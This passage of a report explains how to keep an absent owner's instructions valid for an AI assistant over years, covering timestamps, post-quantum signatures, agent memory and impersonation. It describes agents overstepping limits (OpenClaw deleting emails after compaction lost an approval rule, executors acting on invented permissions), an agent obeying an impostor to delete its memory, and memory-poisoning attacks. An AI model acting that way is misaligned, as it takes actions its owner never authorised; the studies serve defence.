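Haber and Stornetta had already worked on this problem in *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (1991). They wanted a service that couldn't backdate a document even if it tried. In their linking scheme, the service puts information about the previous request into each new timestamp. Request n receives the link

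Lₙ = (tₙ₋₁, IDₙ₋₁, yₙ₋₁, H(Lₙ₋₁))

where t is the time of the previous request, ID is the customer who made it, y is the hash of that customer's document, and H is a hash function. The service also tells each customer who came next. To insert a false entry for May 2028, it would have to fit the entry between two customers who already hold records of each other. Anyone who doubts a timestamp can ask the neighbours.

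Their second scheme needs no central service. The document's hash determines which other users must sign it as witnesses, so a forger can't simply choose friends. But a forger can keep changing the wording until the hash selects only dishonest users. If a tenth of users are dishonest and the scheme requires five witnesses, this takes about 100,000 attempts, which is easy for a computer. With twenty witnesses, it takes about 10²⁰ attempts.

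The company Surety built a service on the linking idea, and from 1995 it used *The New York Times* to publish a weekly hash summarising its recent timestamps. To backdate an entry, someone would have had to replace the newspaper in every library that kept it.

Public transparency logs do the same job online. Google engineers designed the best-known one, Certificate Transparency, after an intruder at the Dutch certificate authority DigiNotar issued false certificates for Google's sites in 2011. The log's operator arranges the entries in a tree, where each node is the hash of the two below it, and signs the hash at the top. To prove that an entry is in the log, the operator supplies the hashes neighbouring the path from that entry to the top. This takes 20 hashes for about a million entries and 30 for about a billion. A second proof shows that today's log contains all of yesterday's entries,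 unchanged and in the same order.

These proofs don't stop a dishonest operator from showing different logs to different people, so outside observers have to compare copies. Log operators can also lose control of their keys. In May 2020 the security newsletter Feisty Duck reported that the private key for a log run by DigiCert, a large certification authority, had been compromised. A thief with such a key can sign a false version of the log, but that version won't match the copies that observers saved before the theft.

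Maria would add a long random string to her instruction and log only a hash of the result. Without the string, a relative could hash "Never sell the house" and look for a match in the log. A log would also let her discover a forgery much sooner. If the assistant accepts only logged instructions, the burglar has to log the forged one in 2031, and an automatic alert could reach Maria that day.

### Renewing the evidence

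A timestamp is itself a signature, so it ages like any other. If the authority used RSA in 2027 and someone can break RSA in 2037, that person can create a timestamp dated 2028. The remedy is to put a new timestamp on the old one while the old one is still impossible to forge. Let Tᵢ be the date of timestamp i, and Fᵢ the first date on which anyone could forge it. The evidence holds if

Tᵢ₊₁ < Fᵢ

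for each timestamp and the one after it, and if nobody can yet forge the newest. Suppose the assistant adds a quantum-resistant timestamp in 2034. The 2027 timestamp then still counts in 2040, even though RSA failed in 2037. If the assistant waits until 2038, the renewal is worthless, because it would look exactly the same on a timestamp that a forger made the year before.

RFC 4998, a 2007 standard for long-term archives, sets out two kinds of renewal. When the timestamping authority's signature method is weakening, the archive only has to timestamp the old timestamp. When the hash function is weakening, the archive has to rehash the original documents with a stronger function and timestamp the new hashes together with the old evidence, which it can't do if it kept only the hashes. One timestamp on the top of a hash tree can cover thousands of documents, so timestamping takes very little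 work per document.

Hash functions do fail. In 2017 researchers at Google and the Dutch institute CWI produced two different PDF files with the same hash under SHA-1, which had once been the standard function. Their method lets someone prepare two texts with the same hash, give Maria the harmless one to sign and produce the other later. It doesn't let a burglar find a new text that matches the hash of an instruction she has already signed, which is a much harder problem.

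The European standards body ETSI combines these methods in its rules for advanced electronic signatures, which have four levels.

| Level | What it adds | Use in 2040 |
|---|---|---|
| B | The signature and a reference to the certificate | Maria's date is only her own claim |
| T | A trusted timestamp | Proves the signature existed in 2027, while the timestamp itself is still sound |
| LT | Copies of the certificates and revocation records | The assistant can check them after the certification authority has closed |
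| LTA | Further timestamps over everything collected so far | The evidence survives the failure of older algorithms |

The copies at the LT level also need timestamps, because a forger may be able to produce old certificates. Cosmic (2026) reported that a researcher had factored the RSA keys of a certification authority that operated in the 1990s. Anyone with a factored key can issue a certificate in any name and backdate it to when the authority was operating.

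Under ETSI's procedure, the assistant would start with the newest timestamp and check it as of today. If it passes, everything it covers existed by the date it gives, so the assistant can check the next older timestamp as of that date, and so on back to Maria's signature. The procedure can return passed, failed or indeterminate. A signature is indeterminate if its certificate has expired and nothing proves it existed before then. That correctly describes the burglar's document, and would also describe Maria's if she had never timestamped it.

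### Whether the certificate must be valid at signing or at checking

Security engineers disagree about which date matters, partly because they use certificates for different purposes. A certification authority has its own certificate, usually from a larger authority, so the assistant has to check a chain of certificates. *Validity Models of Electronic Signatures and Their Enforcement in Practice* (Baier and Karatsiolis, 2009) compares three rules for choosing the date.

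| Rule | Requirement | Maria's signature in 2040 |
|---|---|---|
| Shell | Every certificate is valid when the recipient checks | Fails, because hers ended in 2029 |
| Modified shell | Every certificate was valid when she signed | Passes if the whole chain was valid in March 2027 |
| Chain | Each certificate was valid when its owner used the key | Passes even if the authority's certificate ended after it issued hers but before she signed |

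The shell rule suits websites because a browser has to establish who controls a site now, and a certificate that expired last year is poor evidence of current control. The rule also needs no records of the past. It does not suit documents, because every contract would lose its proof of signature when the signer's certificate expired. The European Union's eIDAS regulation therefore requires, for its highest grade of signature, that the certificate was valid at the time of signing.

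The other two rules work only if the assistant has good evidence of dates. If it relied on the date typed in the document, it would accept the burglar's signature under either rule. The chain rule requires the most evidence, because the assistant also has to know when the authority issued Maria's certificate. Otherwise, someone who stole the authority's old key could issue a certificate today and backdate it.

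Key strength should be judged when the signature is checked. Dark Reading's *DigiCert reaffirms trusted keys enabled with 2048 bit encryption*, a press release about the move away from 1024-bit RSA keys, quotes a NIST rule that software must refuse any certificate whose signing key is smaller than the size approved on the date of checking. Identity can still be judged as of signing, because whether a certification authority vouched for Maria in 2027 is a historical fact. But whether anyone can forge her signature depends on what attackers can do now. Even if the algorithm stays sound, a key's protection starts to decay on the day its owner creates it, according to the security blog Unmitigated Risk, because the older the key, the longer attackers have had to guess or steal it.

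The assistant can combine the two tests by judging the certificate as of the proven date of signing and requiring that the newest timestamp use an algorithm that is still strong.

### Keeping one identity through several keys

By 2040 Maria may have used four or five keys, and the assistant needs to know that they all belong to her. The simplest method is for her to use each key to vouch for the next. In 2029 she writes a statement that gives her new public key. She signs it with her old key, signs it again with the new key to show that she holds that key too, and has the statement timestamped. The assistant can follow these statements from the key she used in 2027 to the one she uses now.

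The burglar can try the same thing in 2031 by signing a statement that names a different successor. The assistant should follow the successor with the earlier timestamp, which is Maria's. But if she had still been using the old key in 2031, the burglar could have named a successor before she did. Samuel Smith's Key Event Receipt Infrastructure, published in 2019, addresses this. In its design, Maria creates her second key at the same time as her first, publishes only the second key's hash and keeps the key itself somewhere else. Only the key that matches the hash can replace the first, so stealing her phone isn't enough to take over her identity.

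The social network Bluesky ranks the keys that control each account. If someone uses a lower-ranked key to change an account's keys, the holder of a higher-ranked key can undo the change within 72 hours. That may be long enough for a person who reads alerts every day, but it is too short for someone in hospital.

If Maria's signing key is lost rather than stolen, her old signatures remain valid, but she can't sign a new instruction, withdraw an old one or introduce a successor key. If her diaries are encrypted and she also loses the key to them, nobody can read them again. If she doesn't know where her phone is, she should treat the signing key as stolen.

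Maria can ask a certification authority to check her identity again and certify a new key. This works only if the authority can tell her from an impostor, and a thief may make the same request. Or she can prepare a backup that no single person can use. *How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) shows how to divide a key among several people so that any group of a chosen size can rebuild it. Suppose the key is 7 and any two of three people should be able to recover it. Maria picks a line that crosses the vertical axis at 7, such as y = 7 + 5x, and gives her three friends the points (1, 12), (2, 17) and (3, 22). Any two points determine the line and therefore the 7. Real systems do the arithmetic modulo a large prime, so that one point alone gives no information about the key.

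However, two of the friends could rebuild the key without telling Maria and sign as her. It is safer to let them approve a new key instead, and to announce the change some weeks before it takes effect. Maria can then object if she still has her old key, and nobody can use the new key to forge an instruction from 2027.

### How quickly algorithms age

Until September 2026, the largest RSA challenge number publicly factored was the 829-bit RSA-250. Gudipati (2026), in *50286...78379 (130-digits)*, dates that record to February 2020 and Eric Lu's factoring of the 862-bit RSA-260 to 3 September 2026. Sixteen days later, Stephen Weis of Anthropic factored the 896-bit RSA-896. Ivezic (2026), in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*, reports that both researchers used AI coding agents, Lu with Cognition's Devin and Weis with Claude. The record rose by 34 bits in those sixteen days,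 about as much as it had risen in the previous six and a half years.

Weis used Claude to adapt existing factoring software to graphics processors (GPUs), and the job took ten days and about 30 GPU-years (Eisele, 2026, *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?*). The agents didn't discover a new way to factor numbers. Finishing in ten days takes roughly 1,100 GPUs running at once, and many companies own that many. According to Ivezic, Weis said publicly that 1024-bit keys are now within reach of many organisations with data centres.

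The 2048-bit keys in common use are much harder to break. Cook, in *New RSA number factored*, estimates that an 862-bit RSA key is as strong as a 74-bit key for a symmetric cipher, where each extra bit doubles the attacker's work. The usual estimate for 2048-bit RSA is 112 bits, so breaking it would take about 275 billion (2³⁸) times as much work.

Google DeepMind's agents, working with cryptographers, then found easier ways to forge signatures and factor keys at 1024 bits, as *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026) reported in November. Neither result threatens keys of 2048 bits or more. One forgery takes four billion requests, according to *Четыре миллиарда запросов ради одной подделки. ИИ испытал границы RSA* (Antipov, 2026), so such an attack is more plausible against a server that signs automatically all day than against Maria's phone.

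New algorithms can fail faster than old ones. HAWK was a candidate for NIST's next group of quantum-resistant signatures that had survived two years of expert review. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how the Claude Mythos Preview model, working with one researcher, found a hidden symmetry in HAWK's mathematics. The work took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000. The resulting attack reduced the expected number of operations needed to recover a key for the smallest version from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million, while larger versions remained impractical to attack. *AI and Crypto, Friends and Foes* (Birch, 2026) reports that HAWK's designers confirmed the finding and withdrew the scheme. They did so the day after Anthropic published the attack. No deployed system used HAWK, but anyone who had signed a long-term instruction with it would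 have had almost no notice.

### The move to quantum-resistant signatures

A large quantum computer could calculate private keys from RSA and elliptic-curve public keys of any practical size, so governments have set dates for replacing both methods. The White House's June executive order, *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026), directs US agencies to use quantum-resistant signatures on their most important systems by 31 December 2031. NIST's final transition report, published in October, deprecates RSA and elliptic-curve methods at all approved key sizes after 2030, meaning that people may still use them but have to accept some risk (Ivezic, *NIST IR 8547 Final*, 2026). NIST will disallow them after 2035 (EconoTimes, *NIST to Disallow Quantum-Vulnerable Cryptography After 2035*, 2026).

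On this timetable, the assistant will check Maria's signature five years after NIST has disallowed the method she probably used. The date is a policy decision, not a prediction of when RSA will break, but it is a sensible deadline for renewing her timestamps. The published order will need the same care. Its file ends with a statement from the Government Publishing Office that nobody has altered it and a time on 25 June 2026, and a historian in 2040 will want proof of both.

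The main replacement signature scheme is ML-DSA, which relies on certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) being hard to solve. In November 2026 Anthropic released a quantum algorithm for related lattice problems. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, explains that the speed-up appears only for mathematical structures far larger than those in the standards, and advises users to do nothing for now. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a group of cryptographers, estimates that attacking even the smallest version of ML-DSA would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations. But the group expects others to improve the attack soon, and can't yet tell whether these improvements will matter in practice.

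Advice differs on how fast to move to post-quantum cryptography. On 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA) and two other US bodies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in use, but saw no immediate and widespread threat. The next day NIST (2026) said it was confident in its new standards and urged organisations to speed up their transition aggressively. Schneier (2026), in *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, was surprised that the NSA called for an immediate move, because the new algorithms are all relatively young. Geller (2026), in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, reported that other experts saw no evidence that AI had broken modern encryption but still recommended switching quickly.

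Protecting signatures against quantum computers is usually less urgent than protecting encryption. A spy can store encrypted messages today and read them once a quantum computer can break the encryption, whereas a forged signature is no use against someone who has already checked the real one. Maria's case is an exception, because the assistant won't check her signature until 2040. Without a timestamp, a forger who breaks her key in 2038 can backdate an instruction to 2027.

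Maria doesn't have to rely on one algorithm. CIRG recommends hybrids, which combine methods based on different mathematics. If she signs with both RSA and ML-DSA and the assistant requires both signatures, a forger has to break both. Another choice is SLH-DSA, a NIST standard whose security rests only on hash functions. Timestamps already need secure hash functions, so this choice adds no new mathematical assumption. NIST also expects hash functions to last longer than RSA. In presenting the agency's plans, Regenscheid (2026) listed symmetric methods, which include hash functions, as remaining approved at 128 bits of strength or more.

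The drawback of SLH-DSA is the size of its signatures. The smallest standard one takes 7,856 bytes. By Regenscheid's figures, an RSA-3072 signature takes 384 bytes and the smallest ML-DSA signature takes 2,420. The size matters to a website that sends signatures to millions of visitors, but not to a woman who signs a few instructions a year. NIST's *Post-Quantum Cryptography* project page lists an April 2026 draft of SLH-DSA versions for keys that sign only a limited number of times, which would suit her.

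Whichever method she picks, the assistant's software has to be able to replace it. NIST (2025) calls this crypto agility, the ability to change algorithms while preserving security and keeping systems running. For Maria's instruction, the assistant could get timestamps from two authorities that use unrelated algorithms, and renew both every few years without waiting for a warning. If one algorithm fails as suddenly as HAWK did, the other timestamp still proves the date, and the assistant can add a new timestamp before the second algorithm fails too.

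## Keeping an instruction accurate in an AI system's memory

Maria's signed record may be in order, but the assistant reads its own notes before it pays the rent, and it may have rewritten those notes hundreds of times in ten years. In *Always-On Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) surveyed 435 works on agents that keep information between sessions. They point out that a stored note can authorize an agent's next action as well as remind it of a fact. A saved login, for example, can give access long after the user meant it to end. They found that researchers have worked more on storing and retrieving such information than on correcting or withdrawing it.

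### How instructions drop out

A language model can read only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. The simplest way to preserve an instruction is to give the model the full history every time, but ten years of messages and bills would not fit. The agent can instead keep a running summary, or structured notes with separate fields for the payee, the amount and the end date. Within a long session, most agents also use compaction. When the window is nearly full, the software prompts the model to summarise the work so far, discards the original text and continues from the summary.

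To test what these summaries leave out, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, gave agents a long programming task with three rules: don't copy the original program, don't use the internet, and don't build on the original in any other way. On average, the first summary omitted 0.92 of the three rules, the tenth 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65, even though the software explicitly instructed the model to keep constraints. The model writes each summary from the previous one, so an omitted rule rarely comes back. The average number of missing rules per summary ranged from 0.51 for Claude Opus 4.6 to 2.73 for GPT-5.3-Codex.

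Some kinds of instruction are more likely to disappear than others. In 44 real coding sessions, the researchers found 269 constraints that users had set before a compaction, and the next summary kept 81% of them. The summaries lost 6.2% of the requirements about what to build, but 35.9% of the instructions about how to work and 36.8% of those about what to leave alone. Salle and colleagues suggest that a model keeps what it needs to continue a task, which doesn't always include what it needs to do the task correctly. On this pattern, "pay the rent" is more likely to survive than "never sell the house". Maria probably wouldn't notice that the instruction about the house was missing, because the rent would still be paid on time.

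### The email agent that stopped waiting for approval

In February 2026, Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, lost hundreds of emails after an AI agent dropped an instruction. She described the incident in posts on X, quoted in Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*. Yue had asked OpenClaw, an open-source assistant, to suggest which emails to archive or delete, and had added "don't action until I tell you to". This had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, during which, she wrote, the agent "lost my original instruction".

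It then started deleting emails. Yue couldn't stop it from her phone, so she ran to her computer and shut down its processes there. She lost more than 200 emails, according to *Meta head Summer Yue loses 200+ emails to rogue OpenClaw agent* (Çıtak, 2026). Afterwards the agent told Yue that it had saved the need for approval in its memory as a hard rule.

Compaction may not be the whole explanation. Yue had tried to remove every instruction that told the agent to be proactive, but said she might have missed one. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, therefore re-created the situation with gpt-oss-120b, an open model from 2025. They gave it an inbox and the same rule, compacted the session after roughly 75,000 words, and then told the agent to continue, but did not authorise any deletions. In 100 sessions, the agent never deleted anything before compaction, but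 it deleted emails in 30 of them afterwards.

The summary lost the rule in 75 sessions, and the agent deleted emails in 28 of those (37%). The agent deleted emails in only 2 of the 25 sessions where the summary kept the rule (8%). When the researchers repeated the rule in the first message after compaction, the agent still deleted emails in 13 of the 100 sessions. Preserving the rule's wording helps a lot but doesn't guarantee that a model will follow it. Ordinary software should also block irreversible actions, such as deleting the diaries, until someone approves them.

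Wang and colleagues also tested a way to preserve the words. A small model reads only the user's messages, copies each limit into a separate list, and attaches the list to every summary. In their wider tests, ordinary compaction kept 17% of limits on average, while the list kept over 90%. However, their method only adds to the list, so if Maria withdrew the rent instruction, the list could contain both "pay $900" and "stop paying", and the model would have to work out which was current.

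### Permissions that nobody gave

Cerruti, Okamoto and Erol (2026), in *Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering*, studied permissions that change over time. Their title refers to an agent's own memory making a forbidden action look permitted, without an outsider planting a false entry. Their test, EAL-Bench, has three parts:

- A writer model reads a long series of office messages, in blocks, and keeps a memory of who may do what.
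- An executor model later receives a request and the memory, but not the messages, and decides whether to carry out the request.
- A hidden ledger, which neither model sees, determines whether the request was really authorised.

In one case, an approver lets a buyer order lunches and coffee from a caterer for up to $6,000, then narrows the permission to lunches only. Later, the company's purchasing system, which can't grant permissions, lists the caterer under lunches and reception refreshments. The writer adds refreshments to the permission anyway, and the executor places a $6,000 order for them.

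The researchers tested seven writers and two executors on purchasing, cybersecurity and finance. The requests in each pair differed in one detail, such as the amount or the date, so that only one was authorised. Neither executor had made mistakes when given a perfectly accurate memory, so later errors would suggest a fault in the memory. The results below are averages across the three fields.

| How the writer kept the memory | Unauthorised requests carried out | Legitimate requests carried out |
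|---|---|---|
| Free text, written once from the full history | 1.3% | 97.4% |
| Free text, updated block by block | 14.9% | 90.2% |
| Structured, written once from the full history | 0.8% | 95.9% |
| Structured, updated block by block | 27.7% | 94.5% |
| Structured, updated, and rebuilt every three blocks | 4.3% | 96.0% |

Structured memory did best when the writer produced it in one go and worst when the writer updated it piece by piece. Separate fields for the payee, amount and date make a permission easier to check, but the writer can still fill them in incorrectly. Updated free text led to fewer unauthorised actions but blocked more legitimate ones, because about half of its updates exceeded the size limit and the software discarded them.

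The fields also let the researchers compare the memory with the ledger before any executor acted. With block-by-block updates, the memory falsely showed permission for 10.5% of unauthorised requests in cybersecurity, 25.9% in purchasing and 45.4% in finance. In a set of 390 trials with such false permissions, the executors acted on 386, or 99.0%. The risk is the product of two probabilities:

P(false permission and action) = P(false permission) × P(action, given false permission)

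For finance this is about 0.454 × 0.99, or 45%, close to the 45.9% of unauthorised requests that the executors carried out. When the researchers replaced the false memory with an accurate one and repeated the 390 trials, the executors acted in only one. Switching between the two executors changed the rate of unauthorised actions by less than one percentage point in each field. An executor that sees only the memory cannot discover that the permission is false, so a more careful executor would not solve the problem.

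The histories are synthetic, so the percentages don't show how often this happens in real offices, but the researchers can trace each false permission to the update that created it. In purchasing and finance, almost all came from restatements, where someone without authority repeated an old permission and the writer changed the record to match. In a further test on purchasing histories that differed only in the number of restatements, false permissions rose from 0.5% of unauthorised requests with no restatements to 17.5% with two. A landlord's monthly statement that still lists "standing payment: $900" could likewise lead an AI system to restore an instruction that Maria has withdrawn.

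Most of the cybersecurity failures, by contrast, happened because the software rejected an update. An officer replaced the whole list of permissions, but the writer's update was too long or malformed, so the old list stayed in place. If this happened to Maria's withdrawal, the assistant would keep paying. The software should alert someone when it can't save a change, especially one that reduces what the agent may do.

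An agent can also mistake its own actions for permission. When the researchers added the executor's decisions to the history, the writers created 171 permissions based only on those log lines, compared with 4 when the researchers added neutral notices instead. In one case, the executor had referred a $5,700 coffee order to a human, and the writer recorded the referral as permission for the order. If Maria's assistant notes that it has asked her about a rent of $1,150, a later update could record the question as her consent.

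### Why a rebuild helps only until the next bad update

A memory writer that updates block by block sees only its existing notes and the newest messages. Unlike a writer with the full history, it can't compare a restatement with the approver's earlier message, so an error in the notes becomes the starting point for the next update. In one set of purchasing tests, 97–98% of errors were still there one update later.

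Rebuilding the memory from the full history removes these errors and can restore permissions that earlier updates lost. But the next update starts from the notes again, and another misleading message can corrupt them. Cerruti and colleagues tested the timing of rebuilds on their six-block purchasing cases, where the misleading messages arrive in the last two blocks. With a rebuild at the end, 2.5% of unauthorised requests went through. With a rebuild at the fourth block followed by two ordinary updates, 48.1% did, compared with 38.0% with no rebuild. The 48.1% and 38.0% figures come from a single run and may differ by chance, but the early rebuild gave no visible protection. Timing also lowers the 4.3% average in the table, because the finance histories end on a rebuild.

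Nobody can predict when a misleading message will arrive, but the assistant knows when it is about to act, so it could rebuild its notes just before each action. That would take 120 rebuilds for the rent and one for the diaries. Even rebuilding every three blocks made the writers read between 1.2 and 3 times as much text. The assistant must also have kept the original messages, and reading them doesn't guarantee the right answer. When executors worked from the full history without a memory, they carried out none of the unauthorised purchases but 33.6% of the unauthorised cybersecurity requests.

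### Agents rarely check a prohibition that looks settled

Linking each note to its original record and opening only the records that matter takes less reading, but the agent then has to choose which ones to open. Nakayashiki (2026), in *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked*, tested how well agents choose. In the main scenario, an agent inherits six one-line notes about a struggling business. One note reports that a targeted discount drove customers away and forbids using it again. The note was accurate when written, but a newer record has withdrawn the ban and nobody has updated the note.

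The agent may open the records behind two of the six notes. If it picks the note about the discount, it sees both the old and newer records. A competitor then cuts its prices, which makes the discount tempting, and the agent has to decide what to do.

The six models in the main experiment opened the record behind the ban in 20.1% of episodes. When Nakayashiki removed only the ban from the note, they opened the same record in 66.9% of episodes. The agents followed the ban in 116 (77.3%) of the 150 episodes where it was out of date and they chose their own checks. The rate was 74.7% both in a repeat with new wording and in a different scenario about choosing a supplier.

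Nakayashiki then used one of the two checks to open the right record for the agent. Decisions that agreed with the current record rose from 34 to 145 out of 150. The agents nearly always responded correctly to the new information, so their main mistake was not looking for it. In ten more models, correct decisions rose from 92 to 247 out of 250.

An agent in real use wouldn't know which note was out of date, so Nakayashiki also tried help that didn't require knowing this. Showing the date of the latest record beside every note produced no measurable improvement. A one-sentence rule telling agents to prefer notes that state a limit or prohibition on an action they are considering raised correct decisions from 16 out of 150 to all 150. That version of the test had three notes with limits and allowed two checks, so an agent choosing among the three at random would have found the outdated one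 two-thirds of the time. The rule may do less well in a memory with hundreds of prohibitions.

The shortage of checks was a large part of the problem. With four checks instead of two, agents opened the record behind the ban in 88.7% of episodes. Maria's assistant has only a few standing instructions, so it doesn't need to ration its checks. Suppose she writes in 2034 that the house may be sold after all, but the assistant's note still reads "never sell the house". If the software opens the original record whenever someone proposes a sale, it will find her later message, and the assistant won't refuse a sale she now wants.

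### What each remedy costs

Making an agent stricter usually also makes it refuse things it should do. Cerruti and colleagues measured both effects for structured memory with block-by-block updates. The figures below give every request equal weight, so they differ slightly from the averages above.

| Remedy | Unauthorised requests carried out | Legitimate requests not carried out |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.5% | 6.9% |
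| Filter permissions by source | 7.3% | 46.8% |
| Keep a log of changes and replay it with ordinary code | 9.3% | 31.4% |
| Rebuild every three blocks | 4.9% | 4.8% |
| Give the writer a written warning | 15.0% | 10.9% |

The source filter deletes a permission if any message it cites came from someone who couldn't grant it. This removes many false permissions, but also valid ones that cite a colleague. For example, it could delete Maria's rent permission because the note also cites the landlord's email with the account number. The filter also keeps outdated permissions if every message they cite came from the right person.

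The warning told writers to record only permissions that an authorised approver had granted. It cut unauthorised actions from 26.6% to 8.5% in purchasing and from 45.9% to 11.8% in finance, without blocking more legitimate requests. But in cybersecurity it raised them from 10.5% to 20.4%. Most failures there were failed saves, which the warning made more common, and the researchers couldn't establish why.

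Rebuilding gave the best results in this comparison, but it required more reading and had the weakness in timing. The log performed worse than its design might suggest. A model read each new block and extracted the changes, the software added them to a record that nobody could edit, and ordinary code worked out the current permissions. The code reproduced the true permissions exactly when the researchers supplied correct entries, but the model often failed to extract a change. A missing grant blocked legitimate requests, and a missing withdrawal left an old permission active. In finance, only 24.4% of legitimate requests went through.

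### Maria's rent in an authorization log

Those results are a reason to improve how entries get into the log. Maria gives few standing instructions, so she can confirm each entry herself. When she writes that the rent has changed, the assistant drafts an entry, she approves it, and her phone signs it. The assistant can still misunderstand her, but she can correct the entry before it takes effect.

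Suppose the rent rises to $1,000 in 2030, and her brother no longer needs help after 2032. An authorization log is an append-only record of every permission granted, changed or withdrawn, and Maria's would have three entries:

| Entry | In force from | Maria's decision | Permission afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Grant | 1 January 2027 | Pay the landlord up to $900 a month | $900 a month |
| 2. Change | 1 April 2030 | Raise the limit to $1,000 | $1,000 a month |
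| 3. Withdrawal | 1 January 2033 | Stop paying | None |

Before each payment, a short program starts with no permission and applies the entries in order. If Eᵢ is entry i and Pᵢ is the permission after it, then

P₀ = none, and Pᵢ = apply(Pᵢ₋₁, Eᵢ)

The program uses only entries that Maria has signed and that are in force on the payment date. For a payment in May 2031, it applies the first two entries and gets an amount of $1,000. For one in January 2033, it applies all three and finds no permission to pay. Over the six years, the assistant makes 39 payments of $900 and 33 of $1,000, a total of $68,100.

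Suppose the landlord emails in May 2031 to ask for $1,150. The assistant may tell Maria about the email, but the limit stays at $1,000 unless she approves another entry. If the landlord's statement for February 2033 still lists a standing payment of $1,000, that has no effect either. The assistant's notes may be wrong about both, but the payment program doesn't use those notes.

A missing entry would still do harm. Without the entry for the change, the assistant would underpay by $100 a month for 33 months, leaving the brother $3,300 short. Without the one for the withdrawal, between 2033 and the end of 2036 it would pay $48,000 that Maria no longer wanted to spend. Numbering the entries doesn't reveal the loss of the last one, which here is the withdrawal, as with the numbered hops in a delegation token. Maria's phone can keep a separate count of the entries she has signed. If the phone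 has counted three and the assistant's copy has two, the program should hold the payment until it finds the third.

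## Telling the real person from an impersonator

The authorization log protects Maria only if the new entries come from her. An impersonator who convinces her provider that they are Maria can register a new signing key, and one who convinces the assistant may not need a key. The request to sell the house came from Maria's account, but that doesn't prove she sent it.

An impostor has several ways to pass for her, and different checks expose them.

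| Way of posing as Maria | What it takes | What can expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Copying her name | A free account with "Maria" as its display name | The account's permanent ID |
| Taking over her account | Her password, her unlocked phone or control of her email | A question sent through another channel |
| Cloning her voice or face | A short recording or a few photos | A call to a number already on file |
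| Planting a false entry in the assistant's profile of her | One chance to make it save "Maria's new number is ..." | A copy of the profile that the assistant can't edit |
| Claiming to speak for her | A family tie and a plausible story | The lack of any authority from Maria or a court |
| Running a digital replica of her after her death | Her old messages and recordings | Evidence of her death and of who runs the replica |

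An impersonator can also combine these methods. A thief who has taken over Maria's email can tell the assistant that her phone number has changed, then answer when the assistant calls the new number to check.

A relative may be who they say they are and still not speak for Maria. If her sister writes that Maria now wants to sell, the assistant can confirm that the message came from the sister, but it has only the sister's word for what Maria wants. It needs Maria's own confirmation or a document, such as a power of attorney, that lets the sister decide.

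### An agent that caught an impostor and then obeyed them

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave several AI agents email accounts, file storage and access to the chat service Discord, then invited twenty researchers to spend two weeks trying to break the agents. One agent, Ash, belonged to a researcher named Chris.

In the paper's eighth case study, a researcher who wasn't Ash's owner repeatedly asked it for sensitive information about other people. Ash refused and said that such requests should go to Chris. The researcher changed their display name to "Chris" and tried again in the same channel. Discord users can change their display names, but each account has a permanent user ID. Ash saw that the ID still belonged to the person it had refused and refused again.

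The researcher then opened a new private channel with Ash, still under the name "Chris". Ash could not access the earlier conversation there. Judging mainly by the name and tone, it accepted the researcher as its owner and began to prepare a shutdown when told to. On the researcher's instructions, it also deleted the files that held its memory, tool settings and records of the people it dealt with. The researcher was also able to rename Ash and reassign administrative access to it.

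In the shared channel, Ash could match the user ID to someone it already distrusted, but in the private channel it had nothing to match the ID against, because its suspicion was part of the shared channel's conversation history. An impostor can leave that history behind by starting a new conversation. Suppose an impostor has a 5% chance of fooling an agent in any one conversation. If the agent forgets each failure, the chance that at least one of 20 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. If the software counts failures across all conversations and blocks such requests after three, the chance falls to about 14%.

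Shapira and colleagues suggest adding the owner's user ID to the instructions that the agent reads in every channel. Ash could then have compared the stranger's ID with Chris's, regardless of what name the stranger used or how little Ash remembered. Ordinary software could make the same comparison before the model reads the message. But an ID belongs to an account, so it gives no protection if somebody takes over the account. It also works on only one service, and in ten years Maria may have left several services and joined others.

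The case study shows that this failure can happen, but not how often. The researchers were looking for weaknesses and didn't try to estimate failure rates. The software was also at an early stage, and Ash ran on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model; other models might have asked for more proof. Impersonation wasn't always necessary, either. In another case, agents carried out most requests from people who weren't their owners, and Ash gave one of those people a list of 124 emails. Checking for the owner's ID therefore helps only if the agent reserves some actions for the owner.

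### False entries in the owner's profile

An attacker can also target the place where the agent keeps its owner's ID. Ash ran on OpenClaw, which stores an agent's instructions, its memory and a profile of its owner in text files that the agent can edit. The previous section covered errors that enter such files without an attacker, but an attacker can also get the agent to write a false entry.

Wang, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent, Their Asset*, tested a two-session attack on an OpenClaw agent connected to real Gmail and Stripe accounts. In one session they tried to make the agent save something false, such as an entry listing the attacker's address as trusted. In a later session they sent a request that would do harm if the agent believed the entry. They counted an attack as successful only if the agent acted without asking for confirmation.

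The test used four models that newer ones have since replaced. When the false entry was about the agent's identity and rules or its owner, the agent saved it in 65% of attempts with Claude Opus 4.6 and 96% with GPT-5.4. Across the four models, harmful requests succeeded 10% to 37% of the time with clean files and 33% to 85% of the time when attackers had targeted the files that hold this information.

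The researchers then told the agents to wait for the owner's approval before changing their identity and memory files. False entries got through in 5% of attempts on average, down from 87%. But the share of legitimate updates that the agents saved also fell, from 100% to between 0.5% and 13%, depending on the model.

That is a serious drawback for an assistant that learns something about Maria every day. It would be much smaller if the lock covered only the few facts that identify her, such as her account IDs, phone numbers, public key and named contacts. These change perhaps once every few years. The provider could keep them outside the assistant's files and change one only after Maria confirms the change through a contact detail already on the list. If she has lost access to all of those contact details, the provider could tell her sister and brother about the change and wait a few weeks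 before making it, as with a replacement key.

### Cloned voices and faces

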